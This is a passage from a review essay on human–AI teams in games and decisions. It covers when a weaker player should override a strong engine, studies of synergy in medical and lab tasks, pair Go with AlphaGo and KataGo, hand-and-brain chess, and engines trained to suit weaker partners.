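Playing one strong move at a random moment did not help, either because the weak player's own move was usually good enough or because the advantage disappeared over the following moves. One well-timed strong move helped more than five played at random moments, which scored 0.585.

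With a fixed threshold, the helper intervenes as soon as its move improves the evaluation by a set amount, 0.205 if it has only one intervention. The better rule compares acting now with waiting. The helper intervenes when

U(s) ≥ W(s) + θ

Here U(s) is the expected gain in the final result if the helper replaces this one move and the weak player makes all the later ones. W(s) is the expected gain from the best opportunity still to come. Keren estimated W from 100,000 stored games, using the move number and the recent evaluations, and found the safety margin θ by trying different values.

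Suppose, with invented numbers and no safety margin, that the helper could gain 0.12 by correcting a move early in the game. If the expected gain from waiting for a later chance is 0.20, it should wait. Near the end of the game, when the expected gain from waiting is only 0.05, it should make the same correction. A helper with several interventions can be less selective at first. With three available, the best fixed thresholds were 0.133 for the first, 0.147 for the second and 0.193 for the last.

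These scores are probably too high for human players, because weakened engines are better than people at winning from a good position. From positions at move 30 where White's expected score was 0.75, the 1500-rated engines scored 0.81, while people with similar online ratings scored 0.64. Keren suggests subtracting about 0.08 to allow for this, which lowers the score for one well-timed intervention to 0.63.

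Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested a similar idea on people. They trained a network on 256 million positions from online games to predict what a player of a given rating would do and how the game would end. Their program replaced some of a player's moves with moves predicted to give the best result, given how that player was likely to continue. In an experiment with 20 players and 600 games, this improved the results of weak and mid-level players. For strong players, it did as well as substituting Stockfish's preferred moves. The sample is small, but the result supports calculating Q from the expected play of the person who will finish the game.

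In all these cases the strong player corrects the weak one, which is the reverse of human oversight, but timing matters in both. How often a person steps in is a poor measure of how useful they are, and someone with limited time or attention should weigh a doubtful override now against a better chance later.

The ability to recognise the right moment to intervene does not carry over to a weaker partner. Keren's helper could estimate U well because it was much stronger than the player it was correcting. A 1500-rated player watching a 3190-rated engine lacks that advantage, and good opportunities would be so rare that the player might wait the whole game for one. Badly timed interventions also do more harm when the weaker partner makes them. A random correction by the strong helper barely hurt White, while a random override in the earlier invented example loses 3.3 points on average.

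### Conditions for synergy

The conditions for synergy are simpler when every answer is either right or wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, analyse yes-or-no judgements, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture. A person and a program each give an answer, and then someone makes the final decision. If the final decision always keeps an answer that both partners share, the team's accuracy minus the program's accuracy is

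share of cases with a correct override − share of cases with a wrong override

When the program is the more accurate partner, the team therefore achieves synergy exactly when overrides are right more often than wrong. This is the earlier threshold with G equal to L. Being right in 29% of overrides was enough for the chess player in the invented example only because good overrides gained more than bad ones lost. As engines improve, their remaining mistakes probably become smaller as well as rarer, which would raise the threshold.

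Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven medical studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the program's answer, and then made a final decision. The overrides in the table are cases where clinicians kept their own answer when the program's was different.

| Task | Clinicians alone | Program alone | Together | Right overrides | Wrong overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 | 238 |
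| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 | 649 |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 | 9 |

Synergy appeared only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the program to begin with. In the other four, wrong overrides outnumbered right ones.

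Campagner and colleagues call this failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong program discourages people from correcting it. But their counts from the knee study suggest that clinicians were instead far too reluctant to accept the program's corrections. Clinicians kept their own answer in 238 of the 284 cases where they were wrong and the program was right. They also kept it in 202 of the 223 cases where they were right and the program was wrong, so they corrected the program often enough.

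A fixed rule for settling disagreements does not guarantee an improvement either. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers partners who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question, so that things a partner rates at 70% turn out to be true 70% of the time. Any fixed rule that turns these probabilities into an answer, such as trusting whoever is more confident, will sometimes do worse than the less accurate partner, unless it almost always follows the same one. There is a guarantee when one partner steps in only to correct the other's obvious errors. Comparing confidence is therefore not enough, but the theorem does not rule out synergy in chess, because a player can look at the board as well as at the engine's number.

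Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) add in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that the partners may be relying on the same evidence. In their mathematical model, people treat a program's advice as independent of what they already know, so they count shared evidence twice. When the two share little evidence, the team is better than either partner until the program becomes strong enough to do better alone. When they share a lot, the team is never the best choice, and the best decision-maker changes directly from the human alone to the program alone as the program improves. Chess is probably near this second case, since both partners see the whole board, although they may notice different things in it. In either case, the program eventually does better alone if it keeps improving and people do not get better at using it.

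### Experiments with people outside games

The medical pattern also holds across a much larger set of human experiments. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average across different tasks, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the better partner alone.

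The average combines opposite results. Where people were better than the program, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but where the program was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the program alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations, so most of this evidence concerns arrangements close to the advice format in chess.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the program. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same procedure for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the program 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%.

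People could have produced the hotel result without any ability to judge when to trust the program. Never overriding it gives 73% and always overriding it gives 55%, so overriding at random in about 22% of disagreements would give the observed 69%. The bird result does require some skill, because the team did better than it would have by always or never overriding. This fits the suggestion, but people also had more to contribute with the birds. If the partners' errors were independent, the human would be right in 61% of the bird cases where exactly one partner was right, compared with only 31% for hotel reviews.

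Newer programs have not changed the overall result. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which produces text or images. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, but only 171 included how the program performed alone. People and programs working together did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone and 0.35 worse than the better partner alone. Synergy was greater when people and programs handled different parts of a task, though this is only a correlation. They checked small samples of the agents' work, so some errors may remain.

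People in these experiments may also have had too little chance to learn when to override. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case, and the typical session had just 30 cases. When the program explained its advice, synergy tended to be positive with this feedback (0.3) and was negative without it (−0.31). None of the experiments varied the feedback directly, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. Chess players can get more feedback by analysing their overrides after the game, but they usually depend on an engine to check whether an engine's advice was wrong.

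### Relying less on the human to choose the moment

A team could let the program decide when the human should act. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Who Takes the Lead?*, using a maze where a language model and a person each controlled a character and only one of them had to reach the exit. On each turn the model decided who would move. When the person had the shorter route, three strong models gave the person the first move in 78–83% of games. Otherwise they almost always moved themselves. When they gave the person the first move, they always recommended a direction. The four human players also wrote the paper, so this is more a demonstration than a general finding. The maze also makes it easy to tell which partner is better placed, since the model can compare the lengths of two routes. Chess has no equally simple measure of which partner has the better move.

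Another approach is to limit the damage from a bad override. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had 1,600 people play a game about containing a wildfire. A program scored the possible actions and removed those that fell too far below the top-scoring one, and the person chose from the rest. The cutoff could be varied from leaving only the top-scoring action to leaving every action. At the best cutoff, people scored about 30% better than people without help and over 2% better than the program alone, although the program was much stronger than they were.

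Narrowing the choice changes the override calculation by reducing the loss from a bad override. In the invented example, if that loss fell from 4 points to 1 and good overrides still gained 10, the human would need to be right only about 9% of the time instead of 29%. But the program's own evaluations determine which moves remain. If it badly underrates a move, it is likely to remove that move from the list, and an override would gain the most in those cases. Narrowing therefore protects better against the human's mistakes than against the program's.

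## Human and engine both move: pair Go and hand-and-brain chess

In pair Go and hand-and-brain chess, the human cannot just copy the engine's moves. Partners in pair Go take turns placing their side's stones. In hand-and-brain chess, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. The partners also have to continue from moves they would not have chosen, usually without being able to ask the reasons for them.

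### The rules of pair Go

Pair Go began in 1990 as a game between teams of one man and one woman. Under the Japan Pair Go Association's *Rules of Pair Go*, the woman on Black's team moves first in an even game, followed by White's woman, Black's man and White's man, and the cycle repeats. Partners sit side by side but may communicate only through their moves, and a pair that communicates in any other way forfeits the game. If a player accidentally moves out of turn, the stone stays and the pair normally loses three points.

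Partners may speak only about whose turn it is and whether to resign. The player whose turn it is may ask for the partner's consent to resign, and the partner may refuse. But asking is optional, and the partner cannot take back a resignation once the player has announced it.

The American Go Association's *Pair Go* says that players have to interpret their partner's moves as well as their opponents', and that some of their partner's moves will almost certainly perplex them. This is hard even when both partners are people who learned from the same books. An engine may have chosen its move because of a variation its human partner would never have considered.

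### What alternating costs

To measure what the weaker partner's moves cost, let E(s, m) be the side's expected score if it plays move m in position s and the engine alone makes all its later moves. Against the same opponents, the pair's expected score minus the engine's is the average, over the pair's games, of the sum of

E(s, human's move) − E(s, engine's move)

over all the human's turns. In a game of 220 moves, each of the four players places 55 stones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human finds the engine's move 35 times and loses an average of 0.01 on each of the other 20. The pair then scores 0.20 less than the engine would alone. To achieve synergy, the human's moves would have to be better than the engine's on balance, including in positions where the human has no idea what is going on.

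The engine's own turns add nothing to this sum, because it plays the move it would have played alone. They still affect the result, because they determine which positions the human faces. AlphaGo and KataGo do not account for a weaker partner moving next, but researchers have since trained chess engines that do.

The Japan Pair Go Association's handicap rules give a rougher estimate of a pair's strength by averaging the partners' ranks. If a 6-dan amateur plays with a 2-dan, the pair counts as a 4-dan. Shin Jin-seo looked about two stones weaker than KataGo in July 2026, so by this rule the two together would be about one stone weaker than KataGo alone. The rule is meant for human amateurs, though, and a partner whose moves are hard to understand could make the pair weaker than its average.

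### AlphaGo with Gu Li and Lian Xiao

The best-known pair Go game with programs took place on 26 May 2017 in Wuzhen, China, at a summit where AlphaGo also played the world's top player, Ke Jie. DeepMind (2017) had announced the format the month before, one of several meant to let people and AlphaGo explore Go together. Gu Li, who had won eight world championships, played Black with one copy of AlphaGo. Lian Xiao, who held two of the main Chinese titles, played White with another. They moved in the order Gu, Lian, Black's AlphaGo, White's AlphaGo. The players had an hour of thinking time and then one minute per move.

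CGTN's *What happens when AlphaGo becomes a human Go player's teammate?* (2017) reports that the partners could not discuss their plans and ran into problems after about 20 minutes. By then the players had placed around 30 stones, and both copies of AlphaGo had begun to play moves that went against traditional Go strategy. Gu and Lian took much longer to think, and play became about ten times slower. Lian used up his hour and then had one minute for each remaining move. He then found a weakness in Black's position on the left side, which led to a fierce fight. Black resigned after 220 moves.

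The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from a DeepMind report, describes a smoother partnership, in which the partners agreed with each other's moves but sometimes surprised each other. The two accounts are compatible, because a professional can accept a partner's move without understanding it. But neither reports how often the partners agreed, and DeepMind had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. CGTN's details about the clock are better evidence of how the game felt to the humans, since players rarely spend an hour on moves they find easy to follow.

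After move 198, when it was the turn of Black's AlphaGo, the program proposed resigning. Gu refused, so the program had to play on. Black placed 11 more stones, six of them AlphaGo's, and Gu agreed to resign only after the program proposed it again.

Gu's refusal to resign did not save the game, but it may have been reasonable. AlphaGo's estimate of the result assumed strong play by both sides, whereas Lian was making every second White move with a minute on his clock. Gu could also make mistakes, but mistakes by both humans make the result less predictable, which usually helps the side that is behind. AlphaGo's evaluation of the position was probably more accurate than Gu's, but Gu could probably better predict how the four players would handle it. Whether to resign was also the only decision in the game on which one partner could overrule the other.

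Afterwards, Gu said he expected to learn a lot from AlphaGo's surprising moves. Lian said the program could bring more imagination into Go and compared it to a human player from several hundred years in the future. He did not think it was invincible. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, likened the game to four painters sharing a canvas. These were friendly remarks at a DeepMind event, and they were mostly about AlphaGo's style rather than what it was like to depend on it.

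The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* joked that humans had finally had a taste of "beating AlphaGo". Each side included a copy of AlphaGo, so one copy was bound to win and the other to lose. The result therefore does not measure synergy, which would have required games between a pair and AlphaGo alone. Later that day, five Chinese world champions played as a team against AlphaGo alone. They could discuss every move and try out variations on a separate board, but they resigned after 254 moves. Free discussion between experts was not enough to make up the difference in strength, though their team did not include a program.

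A similar game followed in July 2018, when Andy Liu and Ryan Li each partnered with OpenGo, a program from Facebook. The organiser, James Pinkerton, says in the American Go E-Journal's *Over 10,000 tune in for Facebook AI Pair Go match* (2018) that it was amazing how often the humans played exactly what the program would have chosen. Frequent agreement would reduce the loss from alternating, but only if the humans' other moves were not much worse than the program's. In the earlier example, the human agrees with the engine on almost two-thirds of the moves, and the pair still loses 0.20.

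### The Neo-Human tournament

On 29 August 2026, eight professionals competed in Tokyo with KataGo as their partner. *井山裕太NHが優勝【パンダネット杯ネオヒューマン（NH）ペア碁大会・決勝大会】* (2026), from the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main organisation of Go professionals, describes the idea as a human and an AI becoming one personality, a "neo-human". The Japan Pair Go Association and a research group that uses pair Go to study AI organised the event as part of the group's research.

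The humans had 30 seconds per move, and KataGo had 5,000 search steps. KataGo also searched while the human was thinking, but never beyond the 5,000 steps, so a slow human partner did not make it stronger. As this was pair Go, the partners would have alternated moves. The organisers placed the tablet showing KataGo's moves so that the players could not see its screen. The professionals therefore had to infer the purpose of KataGo's moves from the stones, without the candidate moves and winning chances that a player in the advice format would see.

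Iyama Yuta won the tournament, beating Ichiriki Ryo, Murakawa Daisuke and, in the final, Shibano Toramaru. All the professionals had the same engine and settings, so the event compared them as partners more cleanly than a freestyle tournament could. But Iyama played only three games, and if all eight pairs had been equally good, each would have had a one in eight chance of winning all three.

Afterwards, Iyama described one difficulty of playing with the AI. He said people value the flow of the game, so they try to find a use for a bad move they have played, while the AI seems to treat each position separately. He saw merit in the human approach but thought people could also learn from the AI's.

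This fits how an engine searches. It starts from the current position, so a stone that turned out badly matters only for what it can still do. This helps a single player avoid spending more moves on a failed plan, but it can lead partners to work against each other. A human might play a stone to rescue a weak group, and the engine might then abandon the group for something larger elsewhere. If the human returns to the rescue on the next turn, the pair has spent three moves without completing either plan. Either partner, even the weaker one, might have done better alone.

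Iyama also suggested that he and KataGo had agreed so often because they held the initiative for much of all three games. A player with the initiative makes threats that the opponent has to answer, which leaves fewer sensible continuations and gives the partners less room to disagree. Freestyle chess teams similarly steered their games into forcing positions. Success may also have made the cooperation feel smoother than it was.

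In an exhibition game at the same event, the top student player and KataGo beat Ueno Risa and Sada Atsushi, the professional pair Go champions of 2025. Under the averaging rule, this could happen without any special teamwork. To use invented figures, if the student was two stones weaker than the professionals and KataGo three stones stronger, the mixed pair would have been half a stone ahead. A single game could have gone either way, but this one illustrates how much a strong program can help a weaker human even when it makes only half the moves.

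Iyama had finished behind an amateur paired with a program before. Pandanet's *Pair Go World Championship 2017* (2017) page gives the results of a contest in which pairs had ten minutes for each of five Go problems. Maya Osawa, a strong amateur, won it with the program Panda Sensei, while Iyama and his professional partner Hsieh Yi Min came third. That contest was a much weaker test of joint play, because the partners did not have to play on from each other's moves over a whole game, and the program might have scored just as well alone.

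Iyama and KataGo won the Neo-Human tournament, which earned them an exhibition game on 27 September against the winners of that year's contest for the world's strongest human pair. This game has the same limitation as the student's. A win would show that a professional with KataGo can beat two professionals, but KataGo alone would probably beat them too.

### Hand-and-brain chess

In hand-and-brain chess, the brain names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the hand chooses any legal move with a piece of that type. In the standard game, the two players keep these roles throughout and tell each other nothing else. If a position has 30 legal moves spread evenly over the six types of piece, the brain's choice leaves the hand with five moves.

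The brain has to consider what the hand will do with the piece. Suppose that the best move on the board is a knight move worth 0.70, but that the hand might choose another knight move worth only 0.35. Any sensible rook move is worth 0.58. If q is the probability that the hand finds the right knight move, naming the knight pays when

0.70q + 0.35(1 − q) > 0.58, or q > about 66%

With a strong engine as the hand, q is close to 1, and the human brain only has to work out which piece has the best move. With an engine as the brain and a human as the hand, the engine has to predict which move the human will choose, and an engine that assumes perfect play will name the knight even when its partner is likely to pick the wrong knight move. A player told to move a knight also has only a few moves to examine and knows that the engine rated one of them highly.

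### Players who could swap roles

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2026) let players choose their role before every move. They recruited 21 members of a chess club, with online ratings from 400 to 2200, and paired each with Maia, set to a rating of 1500. The players knew their partner was an AI but not which one or how strong it was. After practising on four positions, each played one full game against a program rated close to their own level.

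The players made 1,167 moves, 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain. They kept their role on 762 moves and switched on 405, or about a third. The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a score of 0.71. Neither the players nor Maia played these opponents alone, and Maia was much stronger than some of the players, so the score doesn't establish synergy, even though the opponents had about the same rating as the human player.

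Moves after a switch were weaker. Nargund and colleagues used Stockfish to measure how much each move lost, leaving out first moves and positions that were already decided. The average loss was 0.79 pawns when the player had just switched and 0.60 when they had not. After allowing for differences between players, the researchers estimated the loss was about 29% higher after a switch.

The switch may not have caused the loss. Players looked around the board more before switching, which suggests that they were less sure what to do. That uncertainty could have led to both the switch and a poor move. The positions before a switch were not measurably more critical than the others, but that measure does not capture how difficult a position was for a particular player. Maia also made half of each decision, so the loss reflects the team's play and not only the human's. The researchers would have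 to assign some switches at random to find out whether switching does harm.

In interviews, many players said that naming the piece gave them more control, even though the hand makes the move. Some used that control to guard against Maia's blunders. One player, whose trust in Maia fell when an early move lost a knight, chose the brain role to limit the moves that Maia "could screw up in". Another picked pieces that Maia could not easily lose. Here the person narrows the program's choices, the reverse of the wildfire experiment by Straitouri and colleagues. Players tended to choose the hand role when there were too many options and they wanted Maia to narrow them.

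Some players used a role to test Maia. One took the hand role when a piece was under attack, to see whether Maia would name that piece. Others found Maia's mistakes so hard to reconcile with its good moves that they suspected it of playing badly on purpose. The mix probably arose because Maia imitates club players, whose moves are uneven. Another player admitted having no time to judge Maia's moves and kept relying on it in case it had seen further ahead.

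The result of the game probably influenced these impressions. On a scale from 0 to 6, winners rated their team's cohesion 2.82 on average, compared with 1.94 for the others. Winners also reported more trust, although with so few players that difference could easily be due to chance. Iyama's sense of being in step with KataGo deserves the same caution because it followed three wins.

A study of club players paired with Maia cannot show how an expert would share decisions with a top engine. The strongest player in the study was rated 700 points above Maia, so limiting the program's choices was often sensible. A grandmaster paired with Stockfish would have far better chess judgement than anyone in the study but would be the weaker partner in almost every position. Experts might recognise which piece matters and switch roles at better moments, or they might find Stockfish's choices as puzzling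 as Gu and Lian found AlphaGo's. The players also had only one game to learn their partner's habits, which freestyle specialists spent years studying.

The preference for naming the piece may not carry over either. Before playing, 13 of the 21 said they would rather be the brain with a partner who was weaker or about equally strong, but 14 of the 21 preferred to be the hand with a partner rated more than 100 points higher.

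## Training a strong program to suit a weaker partner

When a weaker partner has to continue from an engine's move, the objectively best move can be a poor one for the team. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engine can choose between a sharp line, where a single mistake is costly, and a quiet one. The sharp line is worth 0.9 if the partner follows it perfectly, which happens 40% of the time, and 0.2 otherwise. The quiet line is worth 0.7, and the partner always handles it. On average the sharp line gives the team

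0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

so the quiet line is better by 0.22, although an ordinary engine would rate it 0.2 lower. The partner would have to follow the sharp line more than 71% of the time to make it the better choice.

Skill compatibility is a strong program's ability to leave positions that a weaker partner can play well. A program does not learn this through self-play, because the player who continues from its moves is always as strong as it is.

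### How far engine evaluations mislead people

Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, modelled how hard it is to follow an engine's recommended line. In this model, a player choosing between the two best moves finds the better one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ is the difference between their evaluations and Δ₀ is roughly how large a difference has to be before the player usually notices it. Barthelemy sets Δ₀ at a tenth of a pawn for experts and a whole pawn for beginners. If the best move is half a pawn better at each of eight successive turns, counting both sides, an expert finds the whole line about 95% of the time and a beginner about 2%. The model probably exaggerates the practical problem, since players are most likely to miss the best move when the second-best is nearly as good, and then the mistake costs little.

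Real games show a smaller effect. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within a tenth of a pawn of equality, and compared the results of online games with what the players' ratings predicted. The typical position favoured one side by about two percentage points. The skews largely reappeared in games between a separate set of accounts, so they were not just noise, and the side that did worse also spent longer thinking. But people choose their openings, so some of the difference may come from who plays these positions. Most of the game also remains to be played after the opening, and a sharp middlegame position could easily matter more.

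### Two test formats and three methods

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues built chess programs for weaker partners and tested them in simulation. Each side was a team of one strong program and one weak one. The weak partner was usually Maia 1100, which imitates people rated 1100 on Lichess, a website where roughly 80% of players are stronger. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia 1100 with a small version of Leela, whose strength the researchers estimated at about 3050.

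In the coin-flip format, a fair coin flip before every move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two cannot consult. The strong program therefore never knows whether it will get to follow up its own idea. If a single critical move decides the sharp line in the earlier example, and the program has an even chance of playing that move, the line is worth 0.69, almost as much as the quiet one. Some sequences of coin flips favour White or Black, so the teams played every sequence twice with colours reversed.

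The other format is hand-and-brain chess, with the strong program always as the brain and Maia as the hand. Maia picks at random among the moves of the piece the brain names, weighted by the probabilities its network gives them. Strong human players already adapt to their partners in this game. Hamade and colleagues cite Hikaru Nakamura, who said he often picks an inferior move that suits his partner better when he is the brain for a weaker hand.

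The researchers tried three ways of building the strong partner:

- **Partner-guided search** adds an AlphaZero-style search to Maia. Maia's network supplies both the proposed moves and the evaluations, so the search concentrates on continuations that a weak player is likely to choose. It involves no strong engine at all.
- **Short look-ahead** uses Leela to evaluate positions but simulates the other players' next moves. It needs a model of each of them.
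- **Further training** starts from Leela's network and trains it on 10,000 games between mixed teams of Leela and Maia. The network's evaluations then take account of the weak player's moves.

In the coin-flip format, the short look-ahead program considers five candidate moves. For each one it simulates the opponents' reply and its own team's next move. Either member of each team might play, which gives four equally likely cases, so the value of a candidate is

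¼ × [w(strong, strong) + w(strong, weak) + w(weak, strong) + w(weak, weak)]

The first word in each bracket is the opponent who replies, the second is the partner who continues, and w is Leela's estimate of the chance of winning from the resulting position. In hand-and-brain chess, the program averages over the moves Maia might make with each type of piece and names the type with the highest average.

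### Better partners but weaker players

All three methods produced better partners than Leela. The team scores below come from games against Leela and Maia. The standard errors for the three new programs' scores are about half a percentage point.

| Strong partner | Coin-flip format | Hand-and-brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner-guided search | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
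| Short look-ahead | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Further training | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (coin-flip version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| Maia 1100 itself | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The short look-ahead program's score of 66.5% is equivalent to a lead of about 120 Elo points for its team. Its score of 14% in ordinary chess means it was about 315 points weaker than Leela when each played alone. Weakness did not cause the gain, because Maia did badly in the strong role even though no program could be more like the weak partner.

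Leela, as the brain in hand-and-brain chess, improved Maia's play only a little. Maia playing without a brain still scored 40% against Leela and Maia together, so a brain rated about 3050 added only some 70 Elo points to a partner rated 1100. Replacing Leela with partner-guided search added about another 70 points.

The researchers also trained a version of the further-trained program on Leela's moves from the mixed games but not Maia's. This version was much stronger in ordinary chess, scoring 36.5% against Leela, but less compatible with its partner, scoring only 52% in the coin-flip format. They suspect that learning some of Maia's moves helps the program search the continuations its partner will play.

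### Helping the partner and tricking the opponent

Part of the gain came from the weak player on the other team. Suppose the sharp line in the earlier example also sets a trap, making it worth 0.95 whenever the opposing Maia has to reply. Leela and Maia each reply half the time, so the line's value in the coin-flip format rises from 0.69 to 0.82. This makes it much better than the quiet line, although the partner is no better at handling the sharp line.

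Hamade and colleagues measured how much winning probability each player's moves lost. In the short look-ahead program's coin-flip games, the program lost an average of 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. The program's Maia partner lost 3.37 points per move, and the opposing Maia lost 4.21. The two Maias were identical, so this 0.84-point difference came from the positions they had to play. It was four times the 0.21-point difference between the program's own losses and Leela's.

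To separate the two effects, the researchers built two restricted versions of the program. One looked only as far as the opponents' next move, so it could set traps but could not plan to help its partner, and it scored 62.5%. The other assumed that Leela would always make the opponents' reply, so it did not try to trap Maia, and it scored 57.0%. Tricking therefore gained more than helping, and together they gained less than the sum of their separate effects. For a person and an engine facing another strong engine, 57% is the more relevant figure, because the opponent would have no weak member to trick.

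In hand-and-brain chess, partner-guided search was the most successful program, but with it as the brain, Maia's moves lost about 0.2 percentage points more than the moves Maia would have chosen by itself. The search program's preferred move matched Maia's in 60% of positions, compared with 44% for Leela, so it interfered less. When it redirected Maia to its own preferred move, the opponents' next move lost an average of 4.8 points, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. Only the short look-ahead program improved on Maia's choices, by about 0.3 points per move.

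Hamade and colleagues suggest using skill compatibility to measure whether a strong program's actions are interpretable. By this measure, an action is interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This is a useful test of whether the partner can continue, but weak evidence that the partner understands the action. A player can handle a quiet position well without knowing why the program avoided a sharp one.

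### Unfamiliar partners

In these tests, the programs had an accurate model of their partner, which they would not have when playing with a person. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested them with partners they had not been designed for.

Overestimating the partner was safer than underestimating it. Programs designed for Maia 1900, the strongest version, scored between 51% and 57% with Maia 1100 in both formats. Programs designed for Maia 1100 sometimes did badly with Maia 1900. Partner-guided search fell to 41.5% in the coin-flip format, and the further-trained program fell to 37.5% in hand-and-brain chess. The researchers think these programs played inferior moves to exploit weaknesses that Maia 1900 does not have. With the right model of its partner, the short look-ahead program gained almost as much with Maia 1900 as with Maia 1100 in the coin-flip format (65.5% and 66.5%), so the benefit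 does not disappear as soon as the weaker partner improves.

They then tested the short look-ahead program with models of 23 individual Lichess players rated between 1400 and 1900. The program made its predictions using the general version of Maia closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3%, a lead of only about 23 Elo points. It was clearly better than Leela with 18 of the 23 models, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. In an earlier test with models of two players, the program scored 57% and 53% using a general model but 68% and 66.5% using a model of the specific player, which suggests that a personal model could recover most of the lost benefit.

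The programs did not suit a partner of similar strength that played in a different style. The researchers limited an old version of Stockfish to 25 positions per move, which made it about as strong as Maia 1100. With this partner, the short look-ahead program and the further-trained program each scored 44%, so Leela would have been the better choice. A short look-ahead program with the right model of the partner scored 55%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues, who created Maia, had already reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) that limiting Stockfish's search depth did not make it a good predictor of human moves.

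None of these tests involved people, and Hamade and colleagues left such tests for future work. The models of individual players come closest to human partners, but they are still networks that imitate moves. A real partner might learn the program's habits during a game or lose confidence after a move that looks wrong, and either could change the result.

### Predicting what a partner will do

Human-like engines have improved since those tests. The usual measure is how often the engine's most probable move matches the person's. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier engines on 884,049 positions from online blitz games, which last only a few minutes. The test left out the opening moves and positions reached after a player had run short of time.

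| Engine | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

Some of the progress comes from using more than the current position. Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which may reveal what a player is planning. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock to predict moves in rapid games, which are slower than blitz. The move history raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points and the clock raised it by another 2.4, to 55.2%. Otter was tested on different games from Maia-3, so this figure doesn't show which is better. A partner model that includes the clock would be useful in joint play because the program could choose simpler positions when its partner is short of time.

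No engine could reach 100% accuracy, because different people choose different moves in the same position. A strong partner also needs good estimates of how often people choose each move, which accuracy doesn't fully measure. *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) describes a hypothetical Go position where eight players in ten choose one move and two choose another. A model that gives these moves 80% and 20% has the same accuracy as one that gives them 60% and 40%, since both rank the same move first. But if that move is the one that makes the sharp line in the earlier example work, the line is worth 0.76 according to the first model and 0.62 according to the second. Since the quiet line is worth 0.70, the program would choose the sharp line with the first model and the quiet line with the second.

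Imitation alone works less well for the strongest players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines Maia-3 with Stockfish by giving a small network Stockfish's evaluations of the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely. This raised accuracy in predicting moves from 60.1% to 66.1% in blitz games by players rated above 3000 on Lichess. Strong players calculate, so their choices depend on consequences that a network without search can miss. The gain was very small for players rated 2500 to 2800, but Carlson supplied no engine evaluations for their blitz games, which made up most of the data. It is therefore unclear whether calculation matters less at that level. Engine accounts and accounts that Lichess had flagged for breaking its rules originally supplied at least three-quarters of the data above 3000. Carlson excluded them, which left only 105 players in that group.

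For joint play with experts, this suggests that a partner model would need to predict which moves the expert considers and which of those the expert rejects after calculation. Hamade and colleagues tested no weak partner stronger than Maia 1900 and models of club players, so their results provide little evidence of how much a grandmaster would gain from a skill-compatible engine.

### A Go program that steers the other player

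Researchers at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology have applied a similar idea to Go, where the program plays against a weaker player as a teacher might. *Improvement of Move Naturalness for Playing Good-Quality Games with Middle-Level Players* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) describes a program that combines KataGo with a network trained on strong human players' games. KataGo estimated how many points each candidate move would gain or lose, and the human-trained network rated how natural the move looked. The program could keep a game close without playing strange or obviously bad moves.

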